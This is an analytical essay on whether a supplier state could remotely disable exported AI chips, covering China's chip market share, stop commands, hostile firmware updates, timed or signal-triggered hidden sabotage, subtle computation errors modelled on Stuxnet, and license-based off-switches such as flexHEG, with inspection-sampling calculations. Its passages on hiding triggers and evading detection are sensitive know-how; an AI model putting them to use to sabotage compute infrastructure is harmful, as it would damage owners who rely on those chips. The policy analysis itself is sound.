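American planners have China most in mind as a rival, and China's dependence on imported AI chips is falling. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the company had about 95 percent of the Chinese market before the export controls. For 2025, Tom's Hardware puts Nvidia's share at just under 60 percent, and the brokerage Bernstein at about 40. In the first half of 2026 it was 34 percent, according to figures from the research firm IDC in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips to China in those six months, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei shipped 572,000.

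Bernstein predicted that Nvidia's share for all of 2026 would be only about 8 percent, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). That looks too low given IDC's count, unless Bernstein measures the chips' value rather than their number.

These figures are shares of new sales, but a shutdown would affect chips already installed. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's AI computing power, which implies a total of around 2 million H100 equivalents. If only a quarter of the remaining two thirds came from American chips bought legally, then American chips provided half of China's AI computing power, about a million H100s' worth, at the start of 2026. A quarter is probably too low, given Nvidia's past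 market share.

Huawei would need a long time to replace computing power equal to a million H100s. Epoch AI rates Huawei's best chip at about half an H100, so the 1.5 million chips that Huawei should make in 2026 are worth at most 750,000 H100s. At that rate, replacement would take at least 16 months. Some analysts quoted by ABC News consider Huawei's chip roughly comparable to Nvidia's H200, which computes about as fast as an H100. If they are right, eight months would be enough. In either case, Huawei would have no chips left over for growth in the meantime.

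However, a shutdown might not reach all the American chips in China. They do not need licenses to run, so the United States could disable them only through a hostile update that their owners chose to install, or through a hidden trigger that nobody has found.

How much a shutdown would matter in a war depends on what the chips are used for. Annett and colleagues expect armed forces to use AI to combine data from many sensors, find targets and speed up command decisions. These tasks use models that already exist, and running a trained model takes far fewer chips than training a new one. A government that expected a shutdown could run its military systems on domestic chips and leave the imported ones to companies and research laboratories. China already makes enough chips for this. In a war of a few weeks, a shutdown would then mostly delay the next generation of Chinese models, with little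 effect on the fighting.

In a rivalry that lasts for years, the same delay could matter a great deal. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, measure a state's national power in AI partly by the total computing it can use, and they list AI chips among the things a rival might try to take away. Li found that American chips still do most of the frontier training in China, so a shutdown would do the most harm to that training. If a government believed that its rival was a few months from a decisive advance in AI, it could use a shutdown to try to stop the training run without a missile strike.

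Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recommend that major powers be ready to sabotage each other's AI projects, so that the expectation of sabotage deters each of them from racing for dominance in AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Kellerman notes in *This Chip will Self-Destruct* that they also propose chips that deactivate themselves in unauthorized places, which they present as protection against rogue actors. Kellerman doubts that the chips' use would stay limited to that purpose, and thinks the US government could plausibly order companies to disable chips in wartime.

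A country without its own chipmaker could not move its most important systems to domestic chips, so a shutdown could take away nearly all its AI computing, including whatever its hospitals, banks and army rely on. Such a country is much less likely than China to fight the United States, but the two may well have a serious dispute.

### What a shutdown would cost the supplier

The prospect of losing sales to China would do little to deter the US from shutting down chips there, because Nvidia already expects no revenue from China. A shutdown would put sales to other countries at risk, because buyers there would see what had happened to China's chips.

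The F-35 suggests how those buyers might react. In August 2025 Spain ruled out buying it, and some Swiss politicians wanted to cancel their country's order for 36. But Fortune (2025) links this opposition to President Trump's tariffs and Spain's quarrel over military spending, so fear of a cutoff was at most one reason. Lockheed Martin still expected about 600 F-35s in Europe by 2035. TWZ quotes a British analyst who thinks building a credible British force without the F-35 would take a decade and a vast investment. Customers with no good alternative complain but keep buying, at least for some years, and buyers of AI chips are in much the same position.

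Customers switch suppliers faster when a substitute is available. Days after the Deye shutdown, EG4 Electronics (2024) and its partner Luxpowertek published a statement promising homeowners reliable inverters. Huawei is trying to become an alternative supplier of AI chips, but it cannot yet make enough of them. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that even if Huawei made four million chips in 2027, it would produce only about 2 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. A shutdown would give other governments a strong reason to pay for a faster expansion of chip production, in China or at home, which would reduce the US lead in chips.

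Retaliation could harm the supplier's country more than the lost sales would. During a tariff dispute in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers depend on. China may also be able to disable equipment in the West, if the suspicions about its inverters are right. A government that loses half its AI computing overnight might treat the shutdown as the start of a war and respond with force. That risk matters most in a tense peace, when a bloodless attack would otherwise be most attractive, and hardly matters once the two sides are already fighting.

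A shutdown would also probably work only once against a capable rival. Ruter isolated its buses after a test, without any attack. After a real shutdown, every owner that could would disconnect its chips, refuse updates and replace whatever needed a foreign license. A supplier should therefore save a shutdown for an extreme crisis. But a shutdown becomes less effective against China every year as Chinese chips replace American ones, so a government that thinks a major conflict is coming anyway has some reason to act early.

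### The case that the fear is overstated

No government in these cases remotely disabled equipment that its country's leading manufacturer had sold openly to another state. The Melitopol dealer locked stolen property, Deye's customers were caught in what looks like a sales dispute, and the suspected switches in the F-35 and the Chinese inverters remain unproven. The United States has had decades of opportunities to build shutdown switches into exported weapons but has apparently not done so, though it has withheld support many times.

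A supplier's government can also hold back a rival's computing more easily by stopping chip sales. If the world's AI computing keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, a country that gets no new chips will see its share fall to about a quarter of its present level in 18 months, even if all its existing chips keep running. An export ban is legal, familiar and reversible, and it gives other buyers no reason to doubt that their installed chips are safe. In peacetime, a ban on future chips is a greater danger to a rival than a shutdown. The United States has used export bans against China for years.

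In wartime, an enemy can stop a data center without a remote shutdown by bombing the building or the power lines, or by hacking the cooling system. Clancy and Naugle cite Iran's use of drones against data centers. Justin Bronk, a British military analyst, made a similar point about allies and the F-35 in a post quoted by TWZ. He wrote that if a country also gets its targeting, satellite communications and munitions from the United States, its dependence on the jet's software "isn't your main problem".

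This is a good argument against expecting a surprise shutdown of China's chips on the first day of a war. It is weaker for large numbers of chips spread over many sites, since a few commands could disable chips that would otherwise take hundreds of strikes to destroy. It also holds only if the supplier wants to destroy the owner's computing. A supplier that wants a concession would rather keep the chips intact and offer to turn them back on.

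### Leverage without a shutdown

A threat can work even if the supplier never carries it out. Suppose a country would lose $20 billion if its AI chips stopped for six months, and its leaders see a one-in-ten chance that the supplier would stop them. Their expected loss from refusing a demand is $2 billion, so on average they do better to accept any demand that costs them less than that. If they accept, the supplier gets what it demanded and keeps its customers.

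The leaders' estimate of whether the supplier would carry out a shutdown should depend on what it would cost the supplier. If disabling the chips for six months would cost the United States $30 billion in lost sales and retaliation, doing so for a concession worth $2 billion would be foolish, and the owner can refuse the demand. A threat to delay license renewals by a week is more believable because the delay costs the supplier little, it can end as soon as the owner gives in, and officials can describe it as a technical problem or a review. The supplier can also repeat the delay against a country that has nowhere else to buy. A small interruption is therefore better for applying pressure than a total shutdown, though it does far less damage.

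The pause in aid to Ukraine worked roughly this way. It lasted about a week and ended when Ukraine moved toward the American position. Ukraine had other reasons to keep Washington's goodwill, so it is unclear how much the pause contributed. But Carleton University's account concludes that intelligence support can serve as leverage, and it raises the question of whether similar pauses could follow. Every government that relies on American support faces the same question, even if Washington has never threatened it.

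Kellerman applies the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's theory of weaponized interdependence to AI chips. In their account, a state that controls a central point in an economic network can coerce other states that cannot easily go around it. American companies hold such a position in the design of AI chips. Kellerman accepts that the leverage would disappear if China built good enough chips of its own. It would last longest over countries with no prospect of doing so.

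A buyer can also come to trust its supplier less while the equipment is still in use. When the US government turned down Britain's request for a laboratory, it judged that its partners would assume American good faith, according to a defense analyst quoted by TWZ. By March 2025, several of those partners were publicly discussing whether they could still assume it, although no F-35 had been switched off and nobody had found a switch that could do so.

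The fear is therefore reasonable even for a state that considers a shutdown unlikely. Such a state should most fear pressure in a dispute short of war, and a state with few alternatives is more exposed to that pressure than China is. A promise from the supplier does little to help, because the supplier can break it in the crisis where it is needed. Israel has a better safeguard for its F-35s, because it is the only buyer allowed to operate the jet outside the American logistics network, install its own software and do its own heavy maintenance, although it still needs spare parts from abroad.

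## Stop commands, hostile updates and hidden triggers

A supplier can break its promises in a crisis, so an owner state needs to know what the supplier could do to its chips. If the chips need license renewals to keep running, the supplier can disable them by doing nothing. Otherwise, it must send a stop command, sign a hostile update or build in a hidden trigger beforehand. The owner can try to block the command, refuse the update or look for the trigger.

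### How a stop command would work

An authority, such as the US Department of Commerce, would write a short message and sign it with its private key:

> Order 12: chip 4471 must stop.

The message would travel over the internet to the data center, pass through the owner's firewall and reach the server that holds the chip. The server would forward it to the chip, which would check the signature and the chip number. The chip would also check that the order number was higher than any it had already accepted, so that nobody could shut it down again by resending an old order. The firmware would then halt the computing part until a signed order to resume arrived. A harsher design would destroy the chip by blowing fuses inside it.

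The authority controls only the start of this path, while the owner controls the firewall and the server and can unplug the network cable. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) concludes that no "off" signal can reliably reach shielded, disconnected chips in unknown places.

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, a tamper-proof enclosure around an AI chip and a smaller "guarantee processor" that checks or limits what the chip does. They too conclude that the owner can block a stop command, because the owner decides what information enters the enclosure. They argue that the only reliable remote off switch is a license that expires unless the authority renews it.

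If the chip had its own radio receiver for stop commands, the owner could block the signal by surrounding the chip with metal. The chip could instead require a signed message every week confirming that no stop order exists, and shut down if none came. That would work, but the weekly message would in effect be a license.

Stop commands would therefore be poor at enforcement but useful for sabotage. Suppose the smuggler in the CNAS case has 2,400 chips in China with no outside connection, and a university in Europe has legally bought another 2,400 and keeps them online. If the authority sends a stop command to all 4,800, the university's chips stop within minutes and the smuggler's chips keep running. The command would work against some careless violators, such as a company that rents out smuggled chips over the internet, but a government planning to break a treaty would disconnect its chips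 first.

Requiring several governments to sign each stop command would make abuse harder. Ansari notes that nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail, and it would not stop a violator who never receives the command.

Compliant owners can disconnect their chips too, but many have reasons not to. They may rent their chips to outside customers or have to report to auditors through a tool such as Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence. A data diode, a device that lets data pass in only one direction, can let reports out while blocking incoming commands. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests pointing diodes inward to bring licenses to isolated chips without letting secrets out, but such a diode would also let in a stop command.

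A treaty could instead use a cruder method, in which the owner cuts the power and others verify it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a data center cutting its main and backup power, which outsiders could confirm from its power use and perhaps from thermal images. The owner could also unplug only the AI chips, with cameras or inspectors as proof. Neither option lets a foreign government shut down the chips, but both need the owner's consent, so they suit a pause that both sides want.

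### What a signing key can do

An owner that blocks every stop command may still install the supplier's firmware. Petrie and Aarne report that Nvidia puts an estimated 10 to 40 small processor cores on each of its AI chips. Some of these cores run the chip's management system, which has full access to the chip, including the memory controllers. New firmware for that system could stop the chip, slow it down or corrupt its results. Secure boot would let the firmware run because it would carry the supplier's genuine signature.

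An update might also add a license requirement to a chip that never had one, which Petrie and Aarne present as a relatively simple means of enforcement that needs no new hardware. But the same update, sent under a false description, would let the supplier state disable chips bought without conditions. Buyers of today's chips are therefore safe from a refusal to renew a license only as long as they can trust the updates they install.

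Servers also contain network cards and management controllers, often made by other companies that hold the signing keys for their firmware. Traffic between servers passes through the network cards, so a hostile update to the cards could disconnect the servers in a training cluster without touching the AI chips. An owner state has to consider every company that signs firmware for its servers, and every government with power over those companies.

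A saboteur must also decide when the firmware update takes effect. Suppose a country has 100,000 AI chips and its data centers install updates on 2,000 chips a day. If the update disables chips immediately and the data centers learn of this within a day, they can stop installing it after losing about 2,000 chips. If it takes effect after 50 days, it can disable all 100,000, but the owners have up to 50 days to discover it. A patient saboteur would accept that risk and put a timer in the update, which would then act as a hidden trigger.

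### Delay, review and refusal

A careful owner installs an update on a few chips first and watches them for some weeks. This exposes sabotage that acts immediately, but not a timer set for next year. The owner might look for a timer by setting the test chips' clocks forward. A flexHEG would prevent this test, because the owner must not be able to change its clock. Otherwise, the owner could set the clock back to keep an expired license valid.

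The owner can also keep half its chips one release behind the other half. A hostile update that took effect before the next release would then affect only half of them.

Reviewing the firmware would be better than waiting, but makers usually keep the source code secret. If they published it, the owner could build the firmware and check that it matched the signed file. Reviewers would still have to understand the code, and a deliberate weakness can look like an ordinary mistake.

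Refusing all updates gives the strongest protection against a hostile one, but leaves known flaws unfixed. Once a fix is published, attackers can compare the old and new firmware to find the flaw, which puts chips without the fix at greater risk. If a maker releases security fixes every 90 days and the owner reviews each one for 60 days before installing it, the chips run with published flaws two thirds of the time.

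A company that rents out chips over the internet should install fixes promptly, because criminals are a more likely danger to it than a hostile supplier. Criminals have trouble reaching a military cluster with no outside connection, but a foreign government has more reason to sabotage it, so the cluster's owner can reasonably refuse most updates.

Some enforcement schemes would take that choice away. Petrie and Aarne think voluntary updates are enough if a flexHEG only reports how its owner uses the chip, because the report shows which version of the rules the chip followed. But if the chip must follow new rules, an owner could escape them by skipping the update, so they suggest that each license specify a minimum firmware version.

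Petrie and colleagues give the example of a compulsory update every three months, with the guarantee processor blocking any chip that had not installed it. An owner who distrusted a new release would have at most three months to decide between installing it and losing the use of the chip. The owner might have less time, because the interval is programmable and an earlier update could have shortened it.

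Petrie and Aarne also propose that a chip accept an update only if several parties have signed it. If the owner state's signature were always required, that state could veto a hostile update, but any government with a veto could also delay an urgent fix.

Another idea is to ban certain updates permanently. David Dalrymple, who developed the original flexHEG concept, wanted rules that would limit all future rules, so that no later update could, for example, force chips to report to an authority. Petrie and colleagues consider this probably infeasible, at least in early versions. It would need an unchangeable layer of firmware that was correct from the first day, and an exact definition of a "kill switch".

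A ban on updates that stop chips is hard to define. It cannot be absolute, because firmware must be able to stop a chip that overheats. But if the ban allows safety shutdowns, a hostile update could set the temperature limit so low that the chip never runs. Engineers could fix the permitted range for that limit in advance, but they would have to do the same for every other setting that can stop or cripple a chip.

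### Signals, timers and subtle errors

A hidden trigger can already be in the hardware when the chip arrives, so refusing updates does not remove it. Petrie and Aarne describe two kinds of sabotage that a state might build into a flexHEG: open disruption set off by a signal or a timer, and subtle errors that hold back AI development. Both could also be built into the AI chip itself.

A trigger that waits for a signal has some of the weaknesses of a stop command, but its signal is harder to block. A chip that trains on text from the web or answers the public's questions processes material that outsiders wrote. A saboteur could hide the signal in that material, and an owner who doesn't know what to look for cannot filter it out. However, the owner's software changes the data a good deal before the chip receives it, so the saboteur could not be sure the signal would arrive intact.

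A timer needs no signal, so it works even on a disconnected chip. But the saboteur must set the date it triggers during manufacture, perhaps years before anyone knows whether there will be a crisis. The supplier could secretly postpone the date with each firmware update and stop doing so when a war began. However, chips that missed the updates would fail in peacetime. Some of them would probably be in the supplier's own country, and a large number of chips failing on the same day would be hard to explain.

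Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 and widely attributed to the United States and Israel, is the model for sabotage through subtle errors. It attacked the centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, whose control systems were not connected to the internet. The worm changed the centrifuges' speed while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Centrifuges broke down, and for a long time the operators could blame bad parts or their own mistakes.

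An AI chip sabotaged in this way would keep running and sometimes return wrong results. During training, chips constantly combine their results, so errors from a few can spread through the whole model. The owner might notice only that the model learned less than expected or that training kept crashing.

Ordinary breakdowns would help hide sabotage. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's report that training Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or more than eight times a day. Meta attributed 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware problems. If a saboteur raised a rival's rate from eight interruptions a day to twelve, the rival would lose time and might blame a bad batch of chips.

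The comparison with Stuxnet makes this danger look somewhat greater than it is. A destroyed centrifuge has to be replaced, but AI developers regularly save copies of a model during training and can return to an earlier one. Owners could also look for sabotage by repeating a random sample of a chip's calculations, a method Petrie and Aarne propose for verifying what a chip has been doing.

Suppose an altered chip performs a billion calculations of some kind a day and gets one in a million wrong, or 1,000 a day. If the owner repeats one calculation in 1,000 on a chip from another maker, it will find about one error a day from each altered chip, using 0.1% more computing. Different chips round numbers differently, so this check would miss errors as small as rounding differences. Peacetime checks also cannot find errors that begin only after a signal. Once those errors begin, however, an owner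 that checks would probably notice within days, while Stuxnet went undiscovered for much longer.

Subtle errors therefore work best in a long rivalry, where every month of delay matters. In a short war, a saboteur would gain more by stopping the chips outright.

### Open designs and rival processors

An owner could look for a trigger by comparing the chip with its design, but the makers of the main AI chips don't publish their designs. Nvidia keeps the arrangement of the H100's 80 billion transistors secret.

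Proposed license mechanisms avoid this problem by making the part that outsiders must trust very small. Petrie would scatter thousands of identical "security blocks" across the chip, each of which halts a small but essential piece of it when the block's license runs out. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so even 10,000 of them would take up about half a percent of an H100. Experts from a rival state could realistically examine a published circuit of that size. However, a trigger could still be anywhere in the remaining 99.5 percent of the chip.

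Publishing a design does not guarantee that it is free of deliberate weaknesses either. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, mention long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency weakened two published encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Cryptographers worried for years about unexplained changes to DES's internal tables. Those changes turned out to strengthen DES against an attack that was still secret, but the agency had also pushed for a shorter key, which weakened it.

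Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival states develop a chip's most sensitive parts together and justify every choice to one another. A choice that nobody could justify would then stand out before the chip went into production.

Another option is to run the guarantee processor's logic on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user configures after it leaves the factory. An FPGA's regular structure makes it easier to inspect. A saboteur at the factory also can't know which part of the chip will later do which job, so it is hard to place a trigger where it will work.

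States that cannot agree on one guarantee processor could each supply their own. Aarne and Petrie describe a device with two such processors, one from each rival bloc, that locks if their outputs differ. This stops either bloc from secretly loosening the rules for its own chips, but it also lets either bloc lock the device by making its processor give a different output.

Petrie and Aarne suggest using three processors and a majority vote. A single hostile processor could then neither stop the chip nor free it from the rules. But two rival blocs would have to find a third manufacturer that neither controlled. The vote would not reassure Chinese officials if they suspected that two of the three makers would obey Washington. Petrie and Aarne also warn that using several makers may increase the risk of sabotage by one compromised processor.

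Petrie's security blocks have a similar weakness. Petrie points out that defenders of computer systems normally have to succeed every time, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. Using thousands of blocks reverses this for a violator, who has to defeat most of them to use the chip, but not for a saboteur. Petrie also says that a fault in any one part of the chip makes the whole computation faulty, so a saboteur may need to corrupt only a few blocks. Adding blocks therefore makes it harder to free a chip from control, but gives a saboteur more places to attack.

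Duplicate processors would add some cost, but Aarne and Petrie think an increase from about 5 to 10 percent of the AI chip's price would not ruin the proposal. They also suggest that each bloc could build the tamper-proof enclosures for the other's chips, since it would want them to be strong. They reject this for the guarantee processor, because the bloc that made it could use a deliberate flaw in the license mechanism to restrict the other bloc's chips.

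### Tamper responses

A flexHEG's enclosure has sensors that detect attempts to open it. When they do, the mildest version of the device erases its secret keys. Stronger versions destroy the chip with a surge of voltage, permanently alter thousands of tiny connections inside it, or ignite a thin layer of material that burns at high temperature. Without such a response, a government that broke a treaty could open the enclosures and disconnect the guarantee processors.

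The response that the sensors trigger can destroy the chip, and it is built into every chip, including those of compliant owners. Petrie and colleagues therefore keep the sensors and the response separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can set them off remotely. A hostile update to the guarantee processor could then block the chip but not destroy it. This protection is valuable because the owner could hope to recover a blocked chip after the crisis.

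Separation blocks attacks through the network, but the sensors still react to their surroundings. Petrie and Aarne list changes in temperature and voltage among the things to detect. A serious cooling or power failure might therefore destroy many chips at once, and an enemy could cause one by attacking the building. Designers could make the sensors less sensitive, but that would also help anyone trying to open the enclosure.

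A treaty that only verifies how states use their chips can avoid the danger altogether. Petrie and Aarne consider visible evidence of tampering sufficient for such a treaty. Seals, cameras and inspections can provide that evidence without any destructive mechanism. Since the chips would keep working after a violation, the treaty depends on other states to respond.

### What random inspection can find

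An owner can compare every copy of a firmware file at almost no cost, but must take a chip apart to examine its circuits. Petrie recommends examining a random sample of finished chips this way. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one flexHEG device in 1,000 and photographing the circuits of at least some of those in great detail.

The chance of finding a trigger depends on three numbers. Let *p* be the share of chips in the sample, *d* the chance that inspection of an altered chip reveals the trigger, and *n* the number of altered chips. Each altered chip has a chance of *pd* of being both picked and recognized, and a chance of 1 − *pd* of escaping. If the chips escape independently of one another, the chance that all of them do is (1 − *pd*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

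> 1 − (1 − *pd*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Suppose a country buys 100,000 chips, a saboteur has altered 10,000 of them, and inspectors take apart one in 1,000. The 100 chips they inspect will include about ten altered ones. If inspecting an altered chip always reveals the trigger (*d* = 1), the inspectors have only about one chance in 22,000 of missing it. If inspection reveals it one time in ten (*d* = 0.1), the chance of missing it rises to about 37 percent.

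A *d* of 0.1 is not especially pessimistic. If only detailed photographs reveal the trigger, and inspectors save money by photographing one sampled chip in ten, *d* is 0.1 even when the photographs are perfect. With *p* at 0.001, the chances of finding at least one altered chip are:

| Altered chips | *d* = 1 | *d* = 0.1 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
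| 10,000 | more than 99.9% | 63% |
| 100,000 | practically 100% | more than 99.9% |

Aarne and Petrie give the figure of 63 percent for 1,000 altered chips and perfect inspection. (Their footnote calls the formula the chance that none is sampled, but it is the chance that at least one is.)

Large-scale sabotage is thus much easier to catch than a single altered chip. A spy who wants to steal an AI model may need only one compromised device, which a sample of this size will almost certainly miss. A government that wants to shut down a rival's computing has to alter tens of thousands of chips, and finding any one of them could expose the plot. If 10,000 chips are altered and *d* is 0.1, inspectors who take apart three chips in every 1,000 instead of one raise their chance of detection from 63 to 95 percent.

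Subtle errors are a partial exception. Since chips in a training run combine their results, 1,000 altered chips among 100,000 might do real harm. The chance of finding one of them would be only 9.5 percent with a *d* of 0.1. Repeating calculations is a better defense against these errors than taking chips apart, because it can cover every chip without destroying any.

Aarne and Petrie also propose distributing finished devices to customers at random, so that nobody could steer a compromised batch to a particular buyer. This would make sabotage at the factory much less attractive. If a saboteur altered 10,000 of a million chips and a rival received 100,000 of the million at random, only about 1,000 of the rival's chips would be altered. To disable half of the rival's chips, the saboteur would have to alter half of all the chips. Chip makers now ship particular orders to particular customers,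 so random distribution would need their cooperation or a treaty.

### A trigger in the common design

These calculations assume that someone altered only some of the chips. If the trigger is in the design, every chip has it, and a larger sample doesn't help because each chip matches the design that inspectors compare it with. They would have to recognize the trigger in the design, and if they overlook it once, they will probably overlook it in every chip.

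A low *d* can cause the same problem with chips altered at the factory. If *d* is 0.1 because inspectors photograph only one sampled chip in ten, their misses are independent and the formula holds. If it is 0.1 because there is a one-in-ten chance that their equipment can show that kind of alteration, they will either find it in the first altered chip or miss it in all of them. The chance of detection is then about 10 percent, however many chips they take apart.

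Random inspection works best against outsiders, such as a spy in a factory who might change some chips. The owner state most needs to guard against the supplier state, which can put pressure on the company that designs all of them. For that, the owner needs access to the design, which Nvidia and its competitors do not give to foreign governments.

Putting a trigger in a common design would be a large risk for the supplier. Most of the chips with the trigger would belong to American companies, and a rival that discovered it might be able to use it against the United States, which has far more computing to lose. This is a good reason to doubt that Washington would want a trigger in the chips that American companies use. There is much less reason to doubt it for a model made only for export, as the H20 was for China.

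## Licenses that expire without a network connection

If chips need licenses to run, the authorizer can shut them down by no longer issuing licenses. Blocking stop commands, refusing updates and searching for hidden triggers don't protect the owner from this. Disconnecting the data center from the network doesn't help either, because the chips still need new licenses, which are small files that can be brought in on a memory stick. How quickly the chips stop after the authorizer refuses to renew depends on design details that seem minor, such as what data they retain when the power is off.

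CNAS and RAND outlined the idea in early 2024, and CNAS (2024) compared it to the product keys that unlock paid software. James Petrie then worked out two versions in some detail. One adds the license check to the chip's firmware, and the other builds thousands of copies of the check into the chip's circuits.

### A license check in firmware

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, looked for the simplest scheme that could reach existing chips quickly. Its license contains a chip ID, a license ID and an allowance, followed by the authorizer's signature:

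> Chip 4471, license 12: may run for 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles.

A clock cycle is one tick of the electronic pulse that keeps a chip's parts in step. At 1.7 gigahertz, or 1.7 billion ticks a second, 10<sup>15</sup> cycles last about 6.8 days. Petrie counts cycles because every AI chip can already count them and because they closely track how long the chip has been running. An owner could slow the clock to make a license last longer, but would get no more computing from the license.

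When the chip starts, secure boot first checks the firmware. The firmware then looks in the chip's permanent memory for a license and checks four things:

1. The chip ID matches the chip's own.
2. The license ID is higher than that of any license the chip has already used.
3. The allowance is a sensible number (not negative, for example).
4. The signature fits the authorizer's public key, which is stored in the firmware.

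If the license passes, the chip records its ID as used, adds the allowance to a counter and starts work. The counter falls with every tick, and when it reaches zero the chip halts and checks for another license. If it finds none, it reports an error, requests more licenses and does not compute.

The first check stops one license from running thousands of chips, and the second stops it from running one chip forever. The second check works only if the owner can't erase the record of used licenses, so Petrie suggests keeping that record in the same kind of tiny fuses that hold the minimum firmware version. A chip can blow these fuses but never restore them, and it may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each license uses one fuse and a chip has 100 left for five years of work, the licenses must last 18 days on average, even if the authorizer would prefer shorter ones.

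A hostile authorizer could also exploit the rule that license IDs must rise. Once the chip used a license numbered one million and good for an hour, it would reject every stored license with a lower number. The owner can avoid this by reading each license before loading it, since neither the number nor the allowance is secret.

### Stored licenses and lost allowance

Petrie wants the chip to hold several licenses at once so that work doesn't stop whenever one runs out. This also helps an owner who fears a cutoff, because with eight unused weekly licenses for each chip, a data center could keep running for about two months after the last delivery. The authorizer could limit such reserves by issuing new licenses only after the chips send signed proof that they have used their old ones.

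Unused licenses survive a power failure, but the chip loses whatever remains of the current one. To preserve that remainder, the chip would need memory that only it can rewrite. Otherwise, someone could copy the memory while the counter was full and restore the copy later.

An owner with weekly licenses therefore loses at most a week of licensed use to a single power cut. Repeated cuts are more serious, because each restart uses up another license. An owner with one license running and eight in storage would have none left after nine cuts, which could all happen in a day. The owner could leave the chips off until the power was steady, or ask for more licenses with smaller allowances so that each restart wasted less, although smaller licenses use up the fuses faster.

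A hostile update could also make the reserve useless. The authorizer's public key is part of the firmware, so whoever signs the firmware can replace that key, and every stored license would then fail the fourth check. A reserve of licenses protects an owner only as long as the owner can refuse updates. The same arrangement is useful in peacetime, because new firmware can give the chips a new public key if a thief copies the authorizer's private key or a fire destroys it.

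### Thousands of small locks

The firmware design relies on firmware alone to lock the chip. Petrie concedes that this design is vulnerable to physical attack, and that a single flawed firmware release could be exploited indefinitely on chips last updated before that release. Petrie also expects the license check to be simpler to write than the limit on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia put into some graphics cards in 2021, because the check would not have to distinguish between kinds of work. But that limit is not an encouraging precedent, since within weeks Nvidia mistakenly released a driver that removed it from one model.

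Petrie's 2025 design for embedded off-switches spreads the lock over thousands of security blocks, each with a small job that the chip cannot do without. A block might route data, for example, sending a packet left if its address begins with 0 and right if it begins with 1. Every block goes through the same steps:

1. It generates a random number.
2. The chip collects the numbers from all its blocks, and the owner passes them to the authorizer.
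3. The authorizer signs each number and sends back the signed replies, which are the licenses.
4. The block checks that the reply matches its current number and that the signature fits a public key built into its circuits. If so, it adds to its allowance.
5. It subtracts one from the allowance for every operation it performs, and at zero it stops doing its job.

To use an unlicensed chip, an attacker would have to get around most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them.

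The random numbers prevent reuse of old licenses. Each is 128 bits long, so there are about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible values. A million chips with a thousand blocks each, renewed twice a day for five years, would use up nearly 4 × 10<sup>12</sup> of them. The chance that a new number matches an old one is then about one in 10<sup>26</sup>. (Petrie's own total is ten times too high because of a slip in the multiplication, which makes no practical difference.)

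The circuit that checks signatures has about 9,000 logic gates at four transistors each, which is nearly all of a block's 40,000 transistors. Even 10,000 blocks would fill only about 0.5 percent of an H100.

Renewal is more awkward than in the firmware design because random numbers have to leave the data center each time. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes per chip, so 100,000 chips would need a gigabyte, which fits on a memory stick. But encrypted data looks like random numbers, so an owner can't easily tell whether the file also carries stolen secrets. Petrie acknowledges this concern for isolated data centers. A gigabyte is much smaller than the largest AI models, but it has ample room for passwords and encryption keys.

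### What a power cut does to the embedded design

Petrie specifies that the allowance in every block starts at zero when the chip powers on. A restarted block also generates a new random number, so a license issued for the previous number no longer works. An owner therefore cannot save licenses for later. They can only build up a large allowance in a running chip, and they lose it when the chip loses power.

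A supplier that refused new licenses and also managed to interrupt the power for a second could stop the chips at once. They would stay off until the authorizer signed new replies. Petrie does not describe this combination and treats how the authorizer makes decisions as outside the paper's scope, but the specification leaves little room for another reading. One of the paper's variants also supports this reading. In it, Petrie allows roughly 100 monthly licenses for five years of use, "assuming the chips are not frequently reset". Five years has only 60 months, so the other 40 or so licenses are presumably for restarts.

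Petrie proposes licenses that last for days, so that an owner who loses the connection has time to set up a satellite link or send a courier. The extra time helps only while the power stays on.

Suppose a country has 100,000 chips, each with a week's allowance, and the supplier refuses further licenses on the first day of a war. If nothing else happens, the chips run for another week. If a missile hits a substation that evening and the backup power fails, they stop immediately. Ordinary chips would restart once engineers restored power, but these would stay off until the supplier issued new licenses, even if the outage was brief.

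Batteries and generators would help, but they would have to protect every chip continuously until the dispute ended. Petrie suggests that the blocks could contain sensors that reset the allowance to zero if they detect voltage tampering, and a badly disturbed power supply might trigger them even without an outage. Some chips would also stop working without any attack, since crashes and repairs sometimes require a restart.

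In return, the owner can leave a chip switched on but idle and use little or no allowance, because the blocks count operations instead of clock ticks. A government facing a cutoff could therefore save its chips' allowance for its most important work without switching them off. The firmware counter, by contrast, keeps falling even when the chip is idle.

Starting at zero after a power loss is very useful for enforcement, because a thief or smuggler has to unplug a chip to move it, so it arrives with no allowance. If the smuggler with 2,400 chips in Malaysia had bought the firmware version, the stored licenses could have traveled to China with the chips.

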